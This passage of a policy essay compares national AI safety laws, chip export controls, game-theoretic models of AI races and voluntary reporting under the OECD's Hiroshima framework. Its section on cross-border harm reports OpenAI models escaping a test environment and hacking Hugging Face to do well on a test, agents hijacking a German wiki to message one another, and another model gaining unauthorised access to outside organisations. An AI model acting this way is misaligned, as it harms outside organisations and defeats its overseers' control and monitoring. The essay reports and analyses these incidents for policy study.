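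More outlets report the word as "robust", but this is weak evidence because they may share a source. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) took its wording from the White House press pool, whose notes many reporters use. All three reports agree on the rest of the sentence, where Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which seems broad enough to include domestic law. He announced no new measure and said the technology's "bad elements" needed to be managed very carefully.

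### Strict laws at home

Some American politicians want national action because they want much tougher rules. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

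The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several current employees of AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

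Sanders and Casar see domestic law as the start of an international effort. Their bill would commit the United States to seeking agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the other governments would have to agree within that time.

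Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, supports a federal AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

The bill's drafting is a separate problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' press release had said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by the sponsors' description, the bill would make today's frontier models illegal. The criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

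Reason's reading of this bill is hard to fault, though the magazine is libertarian and would probably dislike a better-drafted bill too. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and thought some Republicans might support it. The day before he first posted about the idea, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

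Politicians on both the left and the right have proposed strict national rules. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket. The penalty for not complying would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders proposed a cruder bill, which would halt construction of data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law (U.S. Senate, 2026).

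Congress has passed none of these bills, and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, still has no federal safety law for them. This weakens the argument that national action is quicker.

### The laws that exist

Other legislatures have done more. The main laws on general-purpose models differ most in whom they cover and how much a violation can cost:

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
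|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the threshold, also risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
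| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
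| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Content and data rules; security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Since 15 August 2023 |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, have it withdrawn from the European market.

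Most large developers show compliance through the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of models with systemic risk promise to decide in advance which risks they would accept, to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and to submit an initial report of any serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The two-day limit would apply to a cyberattack that seriously disrupts a power grid.

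SB 53 focuses more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

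The fines under California's law are small for large developers. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1 million for a violation there, compared with up to $1.5 billion under the EU's rules. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry such a company more than California's fine.

California has kept adding to its AI rules at a pace no international body could match. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which he issued the same month, refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and to AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. By December Newsom was planning another order, to prepare state agencies for new AI laws that the legislature had not yet passed, according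 to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026).

New York copied much of California's SB 53. Its legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the California law. Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, but they leave less opportunity to learn from different approaches.

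China's measures come from a different tradition, that of controlling information. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In practice this works much like a licence, which neither the EU nor California requires. But the measures exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a very capable model, or publish its weights for foreigners, without that process. Since September 2025 separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

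### Controlling chips

The United States has intervened most forcefully through export controls. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and a deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose for building superintelligence. The details have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted every country into one of three tiers of access, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

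Chinese companies found a legal way round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of Trump's speech in Shenzhen, is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Business Standard named Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries where operators would need a licence.

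The rule may well work for a time. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. That would lengthen the American lead considerably. The rule would not make any American model safer, because export controls don't require Anthropic or OpenAI to test anything. It also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips.

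It also weakens the American argument from sovereignty, because the US government rejects global governance of AI while governing parts of the world's AI industry by itself. A data-centre operator in Malaysia now needs US government permission to serve some of its customers, under a rule that Malaysians had no vote on. The June 2026 order that cut allies off from two of Anthropic's models had a similar effect.

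### Do middle powers gain by legislating?

Countries without a frontier developer can't use most of these tools. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks their governments have misjudged what they can achieve. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his view, the EU's AI Act has faltered after repeated delays, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He argues that technology rules could once reach foreign companies because few people paid attention to them, but that this is no longer true. He also argues that international agreements can't bind a US government that regards control of AI development as a strategic necessity. Leicht thinks it is counterproductive for middle powers to try to constrain frontier development, and that they should instead govern how people and companies use the models.

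His point about delay needs some qualification, because the postponements the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not change the start date of the duties on general-purpose models. His political point is harder to dismiss, given what Vance said in Paris about foreign rules for American companies.

Schwab and colleagues reviewed AI provisions from middle powers, covering twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They recorded provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, and eleven had them in all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose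 AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

Four in five of the public bodies involved in AI oversight had mandates that predated general-purpose AI, and incident reports go through channels built for other purposes. A bank might have to tell its financial regulator when a chatbot fails, for example, while the foreign company that trained the underlying model doesn't have to tell anyone. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover how people use a system as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act.

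These figures support much of Leicht's description. Most middle powers don't constrain frontier developers, and their laws apply mainly to the banks, platforms and public bodies that use the models, which is roughly where Leicht would focus effort. The figures are less useful for judging his advice, because Schwab and colleagues counted legal provisions, and a count can't show whether a law made anyone safer or whether a stricter one would have driven developers away.

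One of their examples shows that rules on use don't cover how a model is built. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and on how its developer tuned it for safety. A country can and should prosecute people who make such images, but it can't retrain the model. It could bar public bodies from buying from developers that won't show how they prevent such images, but this wouldn't affect someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

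Schwab and colleagues think middle powers can close some gaps at home before countries agree on which AI abilities to prohibit. A legislature could define general-purpose AI in binding law and give its testing body the power to act on its findings, a power almost none of the evaluation bodies in the survey had. Kenya and Nigeria, rarely counted among the leading AI regulators, are drafting some of the survey's most demanding duties for developers. Whether a San Francisco company would comply with a Kenyan law or stop selling in Kenya probably depends on how many larger markets require the same thing.

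## Whether national rules can contain risks that cross borders

A San Francisco company's model can harm Kenyans even if the company stops selling in Kenya. People who doubt national rules also worry that a careful country may lose out to a careless one, and that developers may move to escape strict laws. The evidence is much stronger for some of these worries than for others.

### How a model harms people in another country

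Most people use frontier models through hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests over the internet. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' security analyses indicate that other criminals and state-linked groups also use AI tools in cyber operations.

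An American regulator could do a lot about the misuse of hosted models. Anthropic could see the hackers' requests and close their accounts, and Congress could require every American host to watch for such use. Congress would have its own reasons to do so, since hackers also attack American targets. A regulator in another country where the hackers have victims can do less. It can ban a model from its own market, but the attackers are somewhere else. The hackers used Anthropic's model even though the company did not offer its services in China.

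Downloadable weights are harder to control. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported a malware attack on government officials, which it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian hacking group. The malware got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. American regulators could have told Hugging Face to block the requests, but the hackers could then have downloaded Qwen and run it themselves. Only the Chinese government could have prevented the model's publication. The commands were fairly ordinary, so the attack is better evidence of how harm can cross borders than of how severe it could be.

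Theft would make a hosted model almost like a downloadable one, though there is less public evidence of this risk. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was building a business in China. He took designs and software, not a model's weights. A developer's own government can demand better security and prosecute any thief it catches, but it can't get the weights back from a country that refuses to help.

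In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of two models during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The models escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Deutsche Welle, 2026). It later found that the models had reached more outside organisations than it first thought, including customers of other AI infrastructure services (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026).

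In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer.

Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model that it ran on its own computers. A worldwide ban on open weights would have removed that option, a drawback to weigh against the danger of publishing such weights.

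### What regulators could do about the escapes

The US government had already intervened over one of the two escaped models, GPT-5.6 Sol. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July. The escape followed within about ten days. A check before release could not have prevented it, because it happened during a company's internal test and the other model had not been released. A domestic rule on how developers isolate models during testing would have addressed the problem more directly, without needing any foreign government's agreement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised tests of models' hacking abilities in August but made them voluntary.

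The EU tried to act from outside in October, when its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported that lawyers disagree about this. The Act may not apply because it mainly regulates models on the European market, and a model in a Californian test environment may not be on any market yet.

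Incident reporting has similar gaps. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but that a developer may not have to report the next one. OpenAI reported the German wiki incident, though the Commission would not say when it did so. It did not report another incident, known as RubyGems, and the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

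Even so, the EU is better placed than a country with a smaller market and no such law. When Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model, a Commission spokesman said the AI Office would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August 2026 (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The United Kingdom has one of the most capable testing institutes in the world but cannot compel anyone to use it. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the institute test their new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

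### A race between two countries

Cross-border harm would be less worrying if every government with a frontier developer had good reason to be careful, but competition can remove that reason. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

In a simple model, two countries are developing the same powerful AI, and each can be careful or fast. Leading is worth 10. They share this evenly if they go at the same pace, but a country that goes fast alone takes all of it. The risk of disaster is 5% if the winner is careful and 25% if it is fast. Each country loses L in a disaster.

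Suppose L is 20. If both countries are careful, each gets half the prize minus 5% of 20, or 5 − 1 = 4. If only one goes fast, the fast country gets 10 − 5 = 5 and the careful one gets 0 − 5 = −5. If both go fast, each gets 5 − 5 = 0. The table shows one country's result for each combination when L is 20 and when L is 40.

| The country's choice | L = 20, rival careful | L = 20, rival fast | L = 40, rival careful | L = 40, rival fast |
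|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | −5 | 3 | −10 |
| Fast | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

When L is 20, each country does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the 4 each they get if both are careful to the 0 each they get if both go fast. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful won't hold without enforcement, because each country gains by breaking it. A penalty worth more than 1 would be enough if each country trusted the other to stay careful. Without that trust, it would have to be worth more than 5.

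When L is 40, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful, because it gets 3 instead of 0, but it still does best to go fast if its rival goes fast. The problem is now one of trust, which reassurance may be enough to solve. A country should be careful if it thinks the chance of its rival being careful is more than 25/L, which is 62.5% when L is 40 and 25% when L is 100.

The switch comes at L = 25. Going fast alone gains a country 5 but adds 20 percentage points of risk, which at that L means an expected loss of 5 (20% of 25).

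Leaders may disagree about L. If one government puts it at 20 and the other at 40, the first will go fast, and the second will too because it expects the first to. That is a good reason for rivals to study the risks together, even if they can't agree on rules yet.

In the example, once one country goes fast, the risk is 25% whether or not the other joins in, so the size of the disaster, L, no longer affects the other's decision, however large it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) develops a fuller model in which a shared catastrophe cancels out in much the same way, and concludes that fear of being beaten will dominate both sides' thinking.

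### What makes a race more dangerous

In the best-known formal model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), developers choose exactly how careful to be. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

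A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of n teams settles on s = μ/(en), or on complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The danger therefore rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as μ rises, because a team then gains little by cutting corners. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

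| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leading team does the same to stay ahead when it sees a rival close behind. Taken literally, this would be an argument against much of the information sharing that governments have agreed to.

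Later work has mostly softened that conclusion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the stronger side doesn't always win. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory very likely. States compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities, but drastically cut safety when they discover a narrow one. Not knowing a rival's capabilities can speed up a race. American scientists hurried to build the first atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail.

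American and Chinese models are only about three months apart on Raschka's measure of public models. So if a lead of a few months would be decisive, publishing exact capabilities could do harm. But governments can exchange incident reports and methods for securing test environments without revealing who is ahead.

Hidden progress looks more dangerous when rivals can keep adjusting their speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two such firms, with safety research advancing at a steady, slower rate. The danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or pace themselves. If it is high, only pacing is stable, partly because a firm that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide new models for a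 while has more to gain by breaking away.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two evenly matched firms at the edge of safety are better off pacing together only if the yearly risk from racing is greater than the extra yearly profit growth it brings. If racing adds 10 percentage points to growth, the risk has to be above roughly 10% a year. This bar is worryingly high because the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, which would presumably count more of the damage.

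More danger does not always make firms more cautious. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes a case in which existing models stay dangerous even after firms stop improving them. In that case, a high but steady risk does nothing to stop the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little to protect.

### Doubts about the race picture

Several researchers reject the assumption that racing is in a country's interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A smaller gain would change the example above. If L is 20 but leading is worth 6 instead of 10, a country gets 1 from going fast alone and 2 from staying careful with a careful rival, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that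 self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Lagging states may also be less reckless than people assume. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that such a state does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable.

Talk of an AI race can help create one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, encourages secrecy, and could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

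There is a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

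The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held up. When they looked again at 2,888 decisions by 338 people, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in their fullest analysis. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, reached statistical significance in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. The finding about copying an opponent is more useful, and it fits the idea that reassuring developers about their rivals can work.

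### Has rivalry shortened testing?

The best direct evidence that competition has shortened safety testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. It said OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some of its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

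AI companies sometimes put safety ahead of rivalry. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, reported that OpenAI dropped its new model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in September 2026. OpenAI was then competing closely with Anthropic and Google for first place. The same month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. These executives seem to see a problem of trust, in which each would slow down if the others did, although a company risks little by saying so.

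All four run American companies, so Congress could set one minimum testing period for all of them without a treaty. This would remove most of the pressure they put on one another. Chinese competition mainly limits how long the minimum could be.

A strict domestic rule can increase global risk if a follower abroad keeps racing. In Gan's illustrative model, a monthly cap on the risk that domestic developers may take makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes one more likely worldwide. The cap mostly slows the leader late in development, when a less careful follower can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. This result depends on Gan's assumptions, including that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

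### Do developers move to avoid rules?

Regulatory arbitrage has been rare so far among frontier developers, largely because moving wouldn't free them from the rules. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based, so a developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to send the AI Office the same reports. California's SB 53 also covers companies based outside the state, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stayed in California since it took effect.

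Companies are more likely to withhold a product than to move. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming law, then said within days that it had no such plans. Meta went further in September 2024, when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta was worried mainly about European data protection rules. Withholding a model protects Europeans from some risks and deprives them of some benefits, but it doesn't make the model safer for everyone else.

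Rules that depend on where an activity takes place are easier to avoid. In June 2025 Getty Images dropped the central part of its London copyright case against Stability AI, which makes image generators, because it lacked evidence that the company had trained its model in the United Kingdom. A country that regulated only the training done on its own soil would have the same difficulty proving where a model was trained.

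The clearest case of AI work moving abroad was Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to get round US export controls, which are much stricter than any safety law. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there.

The mild laws now in force have driven hardly anyone away, but that is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a cap on training. A cap would cost them far more, and the drives in those suitcases suggest that some would go to a lot of trouble to avoid it. Supporters of binding limits are therefore right to want wide membership.

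### Does a strict law spread?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the opposite of a race to the bottom the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in Europe must meet European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Other governments may then copy the law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their competitors to do the same.

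Whether this works for AI depends on how easily a company can treat Europe separately. A company can switch a feature off for European users, as Meta's licence in effect did, but it can't sensibly assess the risks of only the European copy of a model, since every copy has the same weights. If the EU makes a developer test whether its model helps people make biological weapons and fix any problems it finds, users in Kenya probably get the safer model too. The effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security, which matter most for frontier risks.

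Companies' voluntary reports to the OECD on how they apply the G7's Code of Conduct contain some signs that EU rules influence companies outside the EU. Twenty organisations had reported by September 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Drawing on an OECD analysis of the reports, Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted an emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how the organisations govern AI. This evidence is only suggestive, because the organisations were describing themselves and their reports varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was loosely structured. A company can also cite EU law without changing its practices in other countries.

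Other governments have been slower to follow the EU. California and New York chose lighter duties than the EU's, and Schwab and colleagues found no middle power outside the EU that makes developers evaluate their models. The EU's legal powers have not helped British testers, who still have to ask developers for access. On this evidence, EU law probably improves the models everyone uses, but it has not yet given other regulators much more power over the companies.

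### Which risks need other governments

National law can deal with the misuse of hosted models if it is the law of the country where the host operates, which for the leading models is the United States. US law can also deal with rivalry among American companies and the security of their test environments. Other countries would benefit from US rules on all three without signing anything, but their immediate problem is that Congress has passed none. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because it would also need American consent.

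Escaped models also require quick warnings across borders, because the people best placed to notice one may be in a different country from the people who can switch it off. OpenAI's agents, for example, were using a German website. An agreed format for incident reports and a list of contacts would provide most of what is needed, and governments could set up both without accepting any limits.

Preventing the theft of AI models depends more on good security at home than on diplomacy. Allies can share warnings about hackers, but a code of conduct won't deter a government that wants to steal a model.

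A national law can delay the risks from open-weight models while the most capable models are closed, but it can't prevent them once a developer abroad publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. Preventing them would require a common rule on when a model is too dangerous to publish, and that rule would have to include at least the United States and China.

National law also cannot restrain the rivalry between those two governments, because neither can legislate for the other. Talks and shared evidence alone might slow them down if both fear a disaster enough, but if either cares more about winning, only an agreement with inspections and penalties would work.

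## Whether voluntary commitments change what developers do

Nearly all the international commitments that frontier developers have made are voluntary. A voluntary commitment changes what a developer does only if the developer keeps it and would not have done the same thing anyway. Researchers know a fair amount about whether developers keep their commitments, but very little about what they would have done without them. Much of what researchers count as keeping a commitment is publishing a document.

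The G7's Code of Conduct is harder to test than most promises because companies never signed it. They signed pledges to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, but the closest a company can come to signing the code is to answer the OECD's questionnaire about it.

### The Reporting Framework

In March 2024 the G7's ministers decided that the code needed some form of monitoring and turned to the OECD. Seventeen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, helped to shape a questionnaire, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025; HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that twenty organisations from ten countries then tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. After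 the pilot, the G7 planned to cut overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand that participants could use.

The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections:

1. How the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. How it manages risks and keeps information secure
3. What it publishes about its advanced AI systems
4. How it governs itself and handles incidents
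5. How it helps people recognise AI-generated content
6. What research it does or funds on safety and social risks
7. How its work benefits people and the wider world

At first, organisations could report only if their country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adopted the OECD's AI principles. This rule excluded Chinese companies. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule also excluded organisations from 13 countries in the G7's own Friends Group, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

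The OECD says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit, and that its recognition does not certify compliance with the code. If a company described a red team that did not exist, the OECD would publish the description, and an employee, a customer or a journalist would have to expose it.

### A longer list of names

Japan's figures of 19 organisations in the first round and 31 in the second overstate the growth. The 19 were only the first batch, which the OECD published in spring 2025. The first-round total reached 24 by late November and 25 by the end of the year. The OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 of the framework on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November. Only 16 of the original 25 organisations reported again, counting an unnamed American entry that is probably Google's.

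The OECD streamlined the questionnaire for version 2.0 after feedback and another pilot. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the aim as broader participation, from companies that use or supply AI as well as those that develop it. Participation did broaden. Nine of the 31 organisations were French, up from none in 2025, and France's G7 presidency probably helped. The nine include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers.

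The list of reporting organisations has grown, but it does not cover more of the frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and probably Google reported in both rounds. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined in 2026, while Amazon has reported once, but not under version 2.0. The list also includes organisations that are not frontier developers, such as a South Korean preparatory school that has reported twice. Meta, xAI and Mistral have never reported, although Meta and Mistral helped shape the questions.

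### Three studies of the reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), an OECD paper, reviews the first 20 submissions. An earlier OECD summary of the first 19, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, describes the main patterns. Every organisation reported several layers of protection, such as secure test environments and monitoring. Large companies often concentrated on systemic risks such as large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on risks in their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers frequently published details of their models, while those that sell to businesses often gave them only to clients. Information about training data was patchy.

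This study examined what organisations chose to write about themselves. When every organisation claims layered protection, that shows the answer is normal, but not whether the layers work.

For *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema Lab, University of Tokyo, 2025), Ema and her colleagues at three Japanese universities interviewed the people who had written the answers for 11 of the first 19 organisations, seven Japanese and four American. The interviews took place in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each. By July, they had also interviewed Anthropic, the twelfth company.

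Some interviewees had mainly rearranged information that was already public. Others had to collect new data and write new documents, and several Japanese companies struggled to coordinate their departments. Many interviewees said this work was useful in itself because it made different teams agree on who was responsible for what. That is the most direct evidence that the Hiroshima Process changed anything inside a company, but it is modest. It comes from volunteers describing their own work, and better coordination between departments doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

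The interviewees had written for five audiences: international bodies, regulators, business partners, the public and their own staff. When the researchers presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in June, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part. They are probably right, but without such scores, a company with excellent safeguards gains little from reporting, because outsiders can't easily tell its report from a mediocre one.

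Bogen and colleagues looked beyond the framework's participants in a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, developers, users and campaigners. About half of the survey respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the figure doesn't represent the industry as a whole.

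Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The reports described red-teaming but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which amounted to "Does your organization do X?"

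The researchers recommend clearer guidance, some quantitative measures and a note of which parts of a report an outsider has audited, but they don't ask for compulsory checks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since moved to Amazon's cloud business, though the findings are not flattering to large developers.

### Comparing two companies' answers

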